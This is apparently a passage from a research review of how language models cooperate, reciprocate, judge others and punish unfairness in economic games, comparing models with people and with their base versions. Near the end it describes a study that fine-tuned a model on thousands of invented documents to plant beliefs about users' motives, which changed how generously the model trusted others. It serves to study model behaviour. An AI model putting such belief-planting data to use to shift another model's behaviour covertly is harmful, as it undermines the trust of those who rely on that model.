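Overall cooperation varied widely between models, from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Across successive releases of OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 percent in version 2.0 to 57 percent in version 3. Any general claim about how language models reciprocate is therefore likely to go out of date quickly, and may not hold for models released since this study.

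A selfish player can have a high index. Suppose the player's partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. Over ten rounds of the standard game, the player earns 14 points by always defecting and 30 by always cooperating. The most the player can earn is 32 points, by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when the partner can no longer respond.

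This player cooperates after eight of the partner's nine cooperative moves. If it also stops cooperating with a partner who always defects, it never cooperates after a defection, and its index is 89 points. That is almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's index, although this player cares only about its own score.

Like the index in the third version of Leng and Yuan's paper, this one also lacks a neutral baseline. The first round provides a rough one, because the partner hasn't done anything yet. None of the nine models for which Affonso gives first-round figures cooperated appreciably more after a partner had cooperated than in the first round. Claude Opus 4.6 always cooperated in the first round, so a kind partner could not have raised its rate. Its index is high because it cooperated much less after a partner defected.

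People in Charness and Rabin's games also responded more to bad treatment than to good. The comparison with models is only approximate, because a model may cooperate in the first round to encourage its partner. The rate after cooperation also includes the last round, when some models defect regardless of what happened earlier.

Another problem with comparing the models is that they didn't all face the same partners. The nine larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per game and strategy. The other 16 also played against each other. The choice of partners affects the index, because a partner who always defects gives a model nine chances to respond to defection, while a more forgiving partner gives it a mix of cooperation and defection to respond to.

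### Responses to each possible outcome

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this problem by describing the previous round to each model and asking for its next move. They called the two options L and R so the names wouldn't suggest which was cooperative, and collected 50 answers for each of the four possible outcomes. The table shows how often the models cooperated next.

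| Model | Both had cooperated | Only the model had cooperated | Only the partner had cooperated | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | about 100% | about 0% | 54% | about 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

The three approximate figures for GPT-5 follow from the paper's description of its strategy.

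The last two columns are the better test of gratitude because the model has just defected in both, and only the partner's move differs. A partner who cooperated got nothing while the model got 5 points. A model that repaid kindness would be more willing to cooperate with that partner than with one who had also defected.

Only Llama cooperated more with a partner it had taken advantage of. Claude and GPT-4o made no distinction, and Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less. Gemini and GPT-5's behavior resembles a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats a move that scored well and changes one that didn't. Defecting against a cooperative partner scores the maximum of 5 points, so the player defects again, which to the partner looks like repaying kindness with exploitation.

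The first two columns show that every model cooperated much less after its partner defected, which suggests strong reciprocity. But four of the five models had also cooperated every time in the first round, before the partner had acted, and Gemini had done so in 41 of 50 answers. As in Affonso's experiment, this left little or no room for good treatment to raise the rate.

Llama's results are hard to reconcile. It rewarded cooperation here, but in Affonso's games it cooperated slightly more often after a defection. When Pal and colleagues gave it a stated chance of the game ending after each round, instead of saying the game would last "several rounds", it switched to cooperating until its partner defected once, and never again afterward. Llama's response to kindness may depend more on how the prompt describes the game than on what the partner does.

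### When there is nothing left to gain

When both players know which round is the last, a player who cooperates in it gives up points and can't earn them back. Cooperation in that round is therefore better evidence of non-selfish motives than cooperation earlier in the game. Pal and colleagues ran ten-round games between the five models and told them the exact length. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, while the other four models cooperated throughout.

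Affonso's larger study found more defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine but never in round ten, as a selfish player would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, more than the 10 to 20 percent typical of people.

Claude Opus 4.6 probably also took its partner's behavior into account in the last round. Over the whole game, partners had cooperated in 72 percent of the previous rounds, and the model almost never cooperated after a defection. If both patterns held in the last round, its average cooperation rate of 57 percent means that it cooperated with about three quarters of the partners who had just cooperated. Treating partners differently when they can no longer respond is hard to explain as a way of earning points.

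The cooperation could be a habit carried over from earlier rounds. Affonso notes that the Claude models may tend not to reason backward from the end of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 also cooperates with every new partner, so the result is better explained by the model withdrawing cooperation from defectors than by it rewarding cooperators.

When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost every time. If the models had already been cooperating to earn more points, the added sentence should have made little difference. Their usual cooperation may instead be a default that they abandon when given a selfish goal, even though constant defection scores poorly against a partner who responds in kind.

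A cleaner test would compare a game played only once with the last round of a repeated game against a cooperative partner. If a model defected against a stranger but cooperated in the last round with a partner who had treated it well, it would be responding to the partner's past behavior even though it had nothing to gain. Both games would have to use the same models and instructions.

Existing results don't allow a comparison of how models and people repay kindness. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defected in games played once, but the models had been given selfish goals. The games included a version of the trust game in which both players choose at the same time. If the investor invests and the trustee shares, each gets 10 points, and if the trustee keeps everything, the trustee gets 20. The trustee decides without knowing whether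 the investor has invested, so keeping everything can't show ingratitude.

### How models judge people who help or refuse

People can also reward kindness shown to others. In indirect reciprocity, they help those with a reputation for helping others.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested how 21 models judge people who help or refuse to help others. They wrote 43,200 prompts in which one person asks another for help, for example with money or food. Each prompt gives the reputation of the person asking and states whether the other person helped. The models had to call the potential helper "good" or "bad."

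All but one of the models generally approved of helping a person with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing. The exception was the small Llama 2 7B. The models disagreed more about how to treat someone with a bad reputation. Researchers distinguish four rules, or norms, for judging these cases:

| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person | Cooperation in a simulated population |
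|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |

The last column comes from a mathematical model of a population in which everyone adopts the same norm and shares the same opinions. People meet in pairs, and one can give up some payoff so that the other gains five times as much. More successful strategies spread by imitation.

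Shunning does badly because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread. Image scoring counts every refusal to help the same way, so people who refuse to help defectors lose their good reputations. Stern judging rewards people for refusing to help defectors, which makes defection unprofitable.

Most language models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Within most families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing, which excuses people who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Its norm produced the most cooperation when everyone agreed about reputations, but almost none when people formed their own opinions. Someone who justifiably refuses to help a person they consider bad looks cruel to anyone who considers that person good, which leads to more disagreements.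 Image scoring was more robust to these disagreements because it ignores the recipient's reputation.

Nearly all the models also judged people somewhat differently based on irrelevant details, namely the gender and cultural background suggested by their names. The situation mattered more. Judgments were more uncertain when a prompt said only that someone needed help than when it gave a reason.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to groups of three who can each contribute to a common fund. It shows mathematically that the norms that best sustain cooperation all require a player to contribute when both of the others have good reputations, and allow a player in good standing to hold back when exactly one of the others has a bad reputation.

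Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in each situation 50 times. Given only a basic description of the game, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, almost regardless of anyone's reputation. This is essentially image scoring, a simpler rule than the ones Pires and colleagues found in many older models. The prompts may explain the difference, since Wei and colleagues described an abstract game with actions labeled X and Y instead of an everyday request for help.

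Background on how norms sustain cooperation made the models more willing to approve of withholding it, mostly when both of the other players had bad reputations. When only one did, the models approved less than half the time. A group that relied on their judgments would therefore be slow to penalize its first free rider.

Neither study compares the models with people who judged the same cases. But Tewolde and colleagues cite evidence that rules based only on a person's actions fit human behavior better than rules that also depend on the recipient's reputation. If so, the image scoring of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be fairly close to how people behave, even though it is not the best way to sustain cooperation.

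A model gives up nothing by calling someone good, so these judgments don't show whether it would sacrifice some of its own payoff to reward that person. Tewolde and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving models a new partner in each round, along with a record of the partner's earlier behavior. The models cooperated to some extent, but far less than when they kept the same partner. Most of their written justifications referred at least partly to their own payoffs, as one would expect, since they were instructed to act selfishly.

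## How models reject and punish unfair treatment

In their answers, many language models accept low offers that people often refuse. But as bystanders, several of them punish a stranger's unfair split more readily than people do. This contrast combines results from separate experiments, most of them on models from 2024 and 2025.

In the ultimatum game, a responder can punish an unfair offer by rejecting it. Rejecting $2 out of $10 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. In third-party punishment, an observer pays to reduce the payoff of someone who has treated another player badly. A purely selfish player in a single game between strangers would neither reject the $2 nor pay to punish.

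### When the model receives the low offer

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) was an early test in which models predicted how a named character would respond to an offered share of $10. One large model's predictions closely matched human behavior. Its characters almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $1 or less. Smaller models predicted about the same acceptance rate whatever the offer.

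Araujo and Uhlig, who also tested models as proposers, asked each model for the lowest share it would accept or advise a person to accept, rather than asking it to predict a character's choice. The last two columns show fitted values for a $10 stake when the model plays for itself.

| Model | Average lowest share | From an AI | From a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
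| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 19.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 16.5% | 19.3% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 22.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 45.7% | 47.2% |

Four of the six models would accept less than 17 percent on average, well below the 25 percent that Araujo and Uhlig assume people require. The two strict models are the two smallest. The models' figures are stated limits, and a model might not keep to them when it receives an actual offer.

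The models also differed in whether the minimum offer they accepted depended on who was proposing. Llama 3.2 3B's minimum was far higher for a person than for an AI, Gemma's was lower, and Mistral's was almost the same. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference depended on the stake. As the stake rose from $10 to $10,000, its fitted minimum from an AI rose from 2 percent to 53 percent of the stake, while its minimum from a person fell to about zero.

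Sally Blount's experiment with random computer offers is only a rough guide to how people would treat an AI proposer, because her computer gained nothing from a low offer. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* provides a closer comparison. Its participants judged it equally appropriate to refuse a low offer from a person and from a language model, and they didn't object to a language model refusing on a person's behalf. These judgments of what is appropriate don't show what people would actually refuse.

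Refusals can also change as a game repeats. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, the average offer between simulated people fell from 40 to 27 out of 100 over ten rounds. Refusals peaked at 19 percent in round seven and then dropped to about 2 percent, even though offers were much lower by then. Responders with a fixed minimum offer would have refused more often as offers fell. The agents may have become more tolerant, or they may have refused earlier in the hope of getting better offers later.

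### The same models in both roles

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested the same models as victims and as observers, 100 times in each game. In the ultimatum game, they asked each model for the lowest offer it would accept out of 100 points. In a second game, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing back. In a third, the model watched one player take points from another. In both of these last two games, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. The table shows six of the models.

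| Model | Lowest acceptable offer | Punished as victim | Punished as observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 8% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | 79% | 100% |

Every model punished at least as often when it was an observer as when it was the victim, but only the two OpenAI models showed a large difference. Even that difference may have little to do with the role, because the offences also differed. The victim's partner had failed to give, while the offender in the observer's game took 30 points and caused a loss of 50, which looks more like theft.

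Even a model with a low limit in the ultimatum game can give up more to punish a proposer than an observer does. A model that refuses anything below 10 points loses up to 9 points by rejecting an offer, while an observer gives up 6 points to punish. Li and Shirado had no human participants, so their results can't show how far the models differ from people in either role.

### When the model is an observer

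*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults across 796,100 decisions. The agents came from only four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received 1,017 persona prompts copied from the profiles of real participants. The prompts included scores for sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity, which might encourage angry answers. But the personas probably don't explain why the models differed from people, because removing them made the models' patterns less like people's.

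In each trial, two players had earned 30 points together, and Player 1 divided them. The splits ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 in Player 1's favor. An observer had 10 points and could pay a set price of 0 to 9 points to reduce Player 1's payoff to zero. Player 2 kept the same amount either way. Each observer saw all 60 combinations of split and price.

All four models punished more often than people did. At average levels of unfairness and cost, o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times those of people, GPT-3.5's were 35 times and DeepSeek-R1's were 45 times. If people punished half the time, these models would punish 92, 97 and 98 percent of the time, respectively. The estimated difference is even larger for DeepSeek-V3, but the odds ratio printed in the paper doesn't match that estimate.

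The models punished much more at a 16:14 split than at 15:15, and their punishment stayed about as high up to 20:10. People's punishment rose more gradually as the split became more unequal. Raising the cost of punishing by about three points more than halved people's odds of doing it, but had a smaller effect on most of the models. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more, so it may have misunderstood the task. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more like people did.

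The human participants' points were worth real money, though only 0.01 yuan each, while the models' payoffs were imaginary. This difference may partly explain why the models responded weakly to cost. Liu and colleagues also suggest that having no real stakes may make the models more rigid.

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 54 people in a similar game. Two of the researchers also worked on *Outraged AI*. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unfair splits often and largely ignored the cost. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people overall, but punished very unfair splits more often. Llama 3 8B punished often but distinguished less between mild and severe unfairness, and Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished.

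Models that punish do not always punish the unfair player. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public goods game in which players could pay to fine one another after seeing what each had contributed. Some agents fined the most generous contributor from the first round, while a 32-billion-parameter model tended to fine low contributors. Allowing fines did not increase cooperation at any model size, although punishment supports cooperation among people in such games.

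### What the emotion ratings can show

Liu and colleagues asked each observer to rate how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was and how calm or excited it was, both on scales from −100 to +100. Observers gave both ratings after seeing the split and again after deciding. People clicked on a grid, while models wrote the numbers.

All four models reported more negative feelings than people did after unfair splits, by about 19 to 48 points on average. In three of the models, pleasantness ratings were also more closely related to punishment than they were in people. With cost held constant, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

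These correlations don't show that emotion caused the punishment, because an unfair split could lead a model both to give a negative rating and to punish. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking for ratings. Being asked for ratings made both people and models punish more. The increase was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people.

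The researchers interpret this as evidence that an emotion-like state influences the models' decisions. The experiment shows that writing a rating can change the decision that follows. But this could happen even if nothing like an emotion existed before the model was asked for one, because punishing is a more natural continuation of the text once the model has written that it feels very bad.

In the human version, a separate control group solved simple math problems on the same kind of grid, and this did not increase their punishment. The models had no such control, so any extra step before the decision might have affected them. The human and model effect sizes are also hard to compare because people in this part of the study saw much more unequal splits, with Player 2 receiving 10 to 23 percent.

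A researcher could replace the model's rating with a milder one before it decides. If the decision changed to match the milder rating, the written rating would account for much of the decision. To find out whether an emotion-like state exists before the model writes anything, researchers would need to look inside the model, as Liu and colleagues propose.

### Sending less money to someone the model condemns

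Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested whether disapproval affects generosity. Participants learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. They then evaluated "Person X," who said either that the man was more likely to be a doctor or that both were equally likely. Afterward, they could give Person X any part of 30 cents. The human data came from a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, and each model answered 210 times per condition.

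| Participant | Average sent if X said the man was more likely | Average sent if X said equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 cents | 15 cents |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 cents | 14.9 cents |
| People | 3.9 cents | 9.8 cents |

Claude sent 0 cents every time in one condition and 15 cents every time in the other. The temperature was 1.0, so a low setting doesn't explain the lack of variation. GPT-4o sent 15 cents in about 93 percent of answers in the first condition and 99 percent in the second. It rated the person who favored the man 2.8 on a seven-point scale, almost as harshly as people did (2.5), but still usually sent half the money.

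Unlike the punishments in the other games, withholding the money cost Claude nothing, so a selfish player would also have sent zero. The experiment had no condition in which Person X expressed no opinion, so it can't directly show whether Claude punished one opinion or rewarded the other. Li and Shirado's dictator game suggests punishment, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away 41 percent to a recipient who had done nothing. If it normally gives close to half, then 15 cents was roughly its usual gift, and it withheld that gift when it sent zero.

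### A rule or a graded preference

The jump in *Outraged AI* looks like the result of a rule that any unequal split is wrong and deserves punishment. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned such a rule, although they also argue that the emotion results are evidence against a fixed rule.

A dislike of unequal payoffs explains the jump poorly. Punishing a 16:14 split leaves the players with 0 and 14, which widens the gap from 2 points to 14. Even punishing a 20:10 split leaves the gap unchanged at 10.

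The observer might instead dislike having less than the others, since it has only 10 points. In the three-player version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, free punishment is worth 2.5α − 5β to the observer after a 15:15 split, 3α − 5β after 16:14 and 5α − 5β after 20:10. The value rises by 0.5α for each point moved from one player to the other, so the move from an equal split to a slightly unequal one adds no more than any later one-point move.

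A graded preference about how Player 1 behaved is harder to rule out. Suppose an observer punishes when

k · g > c

where g is the gap between the players' payoffs, c is the cost of punishing and k is how much each point of unfairness matters to the observer. With k = 1, the observer would punish in 30 of the 50 trials with an unequal split and ignore slight unfairness when punishment was expensive. With k above 4.5, it would punish in all 50, exactly as a strict rule would. The models' greater negativity after more unequal splits fits this explanation, because their ratings could be graded even when their decisions had reached a ceiling.

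Raising the price of punishment would help distinguish a graded preference from a strict rule. The smallest gap that triggers punishment should grow with the price if the preference is graded, but stay the same if the rule is strict. The reasoning models' greater sensitivity to cost is already evidence against a completely strict rule. Letting observers choose the size of the fine would also help, because a graded preference should lead to larger fines for larger gaps.

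Every unequal split in *Outraged AI* favored the player who made it, so the models may have objected to selfishness rather than to inequality itself. Experiments could test this with a 14:16 split in which Player 1 takes the smaller share, an unequal split drawn at random, or an unequal split in which Player 1 had done more of the work. A model that punished in all of these cases would be following a rule against inequality, regardless of what caused it.

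## What in training could produce this pattern

A model's treatment of other players could come from the text it learned from, from post-training, or from the assistant character that post-training creates. Leng and Yuan suggested that post-training might explain GPT-4's fairness, but they did not test this. They also did not test whether misreading the other player's intentions explained why GPT-4 rewarded kindness only weakly. Later experiments show that post-training changes how models play games, but not yet that it causes equal splits, because two large comparisons of base and post-trained models in strategic games leave out the dictator game.

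The table lists six possible causes and what each one predicts.

| Possible cause | When dividing money | When repaying kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Text that praises sharing | Base models already favor equal splits | Base models also favor repayment, since people praise gratitude too |
| Published experiments in the training data | Gifts match the published results | Repayment matches the published results |
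| Human ratings that reward fair-sounding answers | Equal splits become more common after post-training | Repayment becomes more common if raters approve of gratitude |
| An assistant character with no use for money | The model gives freely at any stake | The model returns money freely, whether or not anyone was kind |
| Training on long reasoning | Gifts shrink | Repayment shrinks when there is nothing left to gain |
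| Poor reading of intentions | No effect | The model responds to a kind move as it would to a neutral one |

### What people approve of and what they do

People praise sharing more than they practice it, and a model's training text contains examples of both. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* measures what people approve of. Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how socially appropriate it would be for a dictator to choose each of 11 ways to split £10. They also asked 1,505 people in the United States to judge refusals in the ultimatum game. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they think others approve of.

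Average approval of the dictator's gift was highest for an equal split, whether a person made the decision or a language model made it on a person's behalf. In actual dictator games, people give much less, about 28 percent on average.

Niszczota and Antoniou also present a standard formula for someone who dislikes falling short of a norm. In a $10 dictator game with a norm of giving $5, the utility of a gift g below $5 would be

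u = m · (10 − g) − γ · (5 − g)²

where γ (gamma) is the person's sensitivity to the norm and m is the weight on money, which the original formula fixes at 1. Utility is highest at

g = 5 − m / (2γ)

or at zero if that number is negative. With m = 1, a person with a γ of 0.25 gives $3, and one with a γ of 0.1 gives nothing. No value of γ leads to a gift of $5 as long as money matters at all. Everyone can therefore agree that half is the right amount while almost everyone gives less.

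The raters who score a chatbot's answers resemble the people who judged the splits more than they resemble dictators, because they give up no money by approving of generosity. A model trained on their approval would learn the norm for sharing rather than how people actually share. This is an inference, since Niszczota and Antoniou did not study training data. Raters probably see few answers about dictator games, so the model would have to generalize from other topics.

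Text that praises sharing could teach the same norm without any raters. But a model trained only to predict text should reproduce some of the variety in its training text, including selfish choices in the dictator game. Text alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why GPT-4o gave exactly half 100 times out of 100.

### Published experiments in the training data

Training data includes descriptions of the games that researchers use to test models. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* notes that Charness and Rabin's experiment is almost certainly in the training data of all four models it tested. The four models still chose differently, which would be surprising if they were all repeating the same published results.

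Training on an experiment's results also does not ensure that a model will predict them accurately. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) had GPT-4 predict giving in dictator games whose results were online before 2021, early enough that they could have been in its training data. In one version, dictators could also take money from the other player. GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 0.177, but the real average was −0.167, meaning dictators took more than they gave.

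Recall probably matters more when a model reasons at length. DeepSeek-R1, for example, cited typical human offers while deciding what to offer. To separate recall from attention to payoffs, a researcher can change a game so that repeating the well-known result earns less than another choice. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this with an ultimatum game in which a responder who refuses receives 40 points. Responders face fixed offers from 10 to 50 points in both the ordinary game and the altered one. People usually accept offers of 33 or 37 in the ordinary game, so a model that follows the published pattern would accept them in both versions. A model that attends to the payoffs would refuse them in the altered version, where refusing earns more.

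Training on published experiments is a weak explanation for equal splits, because a model that imitated the participants would give nothing about a third of the time.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It then learns from human preferences or automatic rewards. For a common form of that second step, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the ideal result as

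new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / k)

where r is the reward for the answer and k sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. Suppose a model starts out like the dictators in Engel's meta-analysis, 17 percent of whom gave half. If an equal split earns 3k more reward than any other gift, equal splits rise to 80 percent of answers. If it earns 5k more, they rise to 97 percent. A steady preference among raters could therefore turn one common human choice into almost the only one. That would explain both the large gifts and the narrow spread of answers.

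The most detailed test of how each training stage changes play produced results less favorable to post-training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of open models, comparing a base version, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after preference or reward training. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 earlier rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated in five games, with ranges across four payoff settings.

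| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a common fund | 57–60% | 34–43% | 31–42% |
| Take less from a shared resource | 62–68% | 27–33% | 20–26% |
| Pay so that others gain | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |
| Volunteer for a task that one player must do | 70–81% | 42–52% | 34–46% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 86–87% | 72–81% | 70–85% |

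The rates fall from left to right, whereas they would rise if post-training simply made models nicer. Most of the drop comes at the first step, before any training on preferences or rewards. Post-trained models also cooperated less in a trust game with one investor and two trustees, but the reported rate combines both roles, so it doesn't measure repayment separately.

Post-trained models may cooperate less because they are better at following instructions, and the prompts told players to maximize their long-run points. The base models' higher cooperation may not reflect kindness. In the game where players pay so that others gain, they cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time whether the total benefit to others was 1.1 or 2.4 times the cost, which is close to what random choice would produce. Self-play also magnifies differences between models, because a model that withdraws cooperation plays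 against copies of itself that do the same.

Liu and colleagues found a different pattern in single decisions, where the prompt mentioned no past or future rounds. Models with preference or reward training contributed to the common fund about 9 percentage points more often than models with only supervised fine-tuning. This difference disappeared in repeated play. These results fit the idea that ratings encourage a cooperative first answer, although the difference did not appear in every game.

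Past play affected models more after post-training. Showing models 40 earlier rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the second step. In a separate test, showing post-trained models the record of past play lowered their contributions even when they were told that the current round was the last, so they were responding to past behavior when they had nothing to gain from it. Because they cooperated less, the response looks more like negative reciprocity than gratitude.

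Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions. They gave each model the rules and history of a game that a person had played, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next move. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games played once, the post-trained model did better in 57 of 71.

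The same reversal happened within games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models did better in 61 of 93 comparisons, but in later rounds they did better in only 4 of 86. Post-training seems to make models worse at predicting how people respond to earlier treatment, which could contribute to unusual reciprocity. But the comparison doesn't show whether post-trained models predict too little gratitude, too little retaliation or something else. A model can also predict others badly and still repay kindness itself.

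Shapira and colleagues attribute the results to a bias toward "normative" behavior, but they use the word in two senses. One is the cooperative and fair behavior that raters approve of. The other is equilibrium play. For games played once, they measured how close predictions came to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium of a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect, and a selfish player in the dictator game gives nothing, so predictions closer to equilibrium are not evidence of a stronger preference for fairness.

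Evidence from outside economic games supports the idea that post-training shifts models away from human behavior in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predicted the choices of 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Base models predicted them better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference for models trained to follow instructions was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-trained models give less varied answers, but this did not fully explain the difference. These results do not show that the shift is toward equality.

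Post-training pushes only some models toward social norms. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines conflicts between a cultural norm and a person's own preference. Training to follow instructions made the DeepSeek and Mistral models favor the norm more often, but it made the Llama and Qwen models more willing to allow the preference. The effect of post-training on fairness may likewise depend on each developer's examples and raters.

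### An assistant with no use for money

A chatbot can't spend what it wins, and developers train it to be helpful. In the norm formula, the best gift approaches $5 as m, the weight on money, falls toward zero, as long as sensitivity to the norm is above zero. A model could therefore split equally every time without caring much about fairness, because it has no reason to keep more for itself. People may also expect an AI to need less. In Niszczota and Antoniou's study, nearly twice as many participants gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when a language model was deciding.

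The idea fits some results. For example, raising the stated stakes made little difference in Leng and Yuan's later study. But a player who doesn't need money loses nothing by refusing an unfair offer, so such a model should refuse low offers more often than people do. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which were willing to accept less than people were. DeepSeek-V3 was the only exception. An assistant's habit of agreeing might explain this, but that would be a separate cause.

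GPT-4 usually kept all 800 units after a kind move in the original experiment, which is also hard to reconcile with indifference to money. It is more plausible that money has no fixed value for a model and the prompt supplies one. That would explain why one added sentence about maximizing points made several models defect almost every time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Researchers could test this by giving a model a task that costs money to finish and checking whether its gifts fall.

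### Training on long reasoning

Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The table shows the average dictator gift and the rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

| Models compared | Gift, ordinary | Gift, reasoning | Cooperation, ordinary | Cooperation, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% | 95% | 16% |
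| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41.0% | 32.1% | 100% | 96% |

Gifts fell in all four comparisons. In the first three, the two models may differ in more than their reasoning. The Claude comparison isolates reasoning better because extended thinking is a setting on the same model. Claude's gifts fell by 9 percentage points, though it kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

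Reasoning can also reduce cooperation in a model not built for long reasoning. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through 15 steps before answering, its cooperation in a public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one list ended with a reminder to protect its self-interest, so the steps it wrote may have influenced its decision.

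Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback taught the models to give, while reasoning methods carried over a competitive tendency from programs built to win at poker, but they tested neither idea. The answers that reasoning training rewards may matter more than where its methods came from. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on economics problems. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 48 to 63 percent, and it reached a Nash equilibrium more often in games it had not been trained on. Many textbook problems assume self-interested players, so a model that learns to solve them may also learn to treat self-interest as the correct answer.

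Longer reasoning can make a model more generous, as it did in Leng and Yuan's later study when GPT-4 and Mixtral were asked to reason step by step. Reasoning training can't explain the original profile, because GPT-4 came out before reasoning models and because such training mostly reduces giving. It more plausibly explains why some newer models, such as DeepSeek-R1, give little.

### Expectations about other players

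A model may repay kindness weakly because it doesn't recognize an act as kind. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about people's motives change how it treats them. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 12,358 invented documents each, including news articles, research papers and forum threads. The documents described the same tasks but gave chatbot users different motives. Users mostly wanted to help others in the prosocial version and to exploit them in the antisocial version. Two other versions served as controls. None of the documents instructed the model to be generous or selfish.

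Each copy then played the investor in a trust game, with $10 to send and a record of how the other player had treated earlier partners. In some games a random device decided how much to return, but its record was the same as the person's.

| Who decides the return | Record of ten exchanges | Sent by prosocial copies | Sent by antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
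| A user of an AI assistant | Generous | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.20 |

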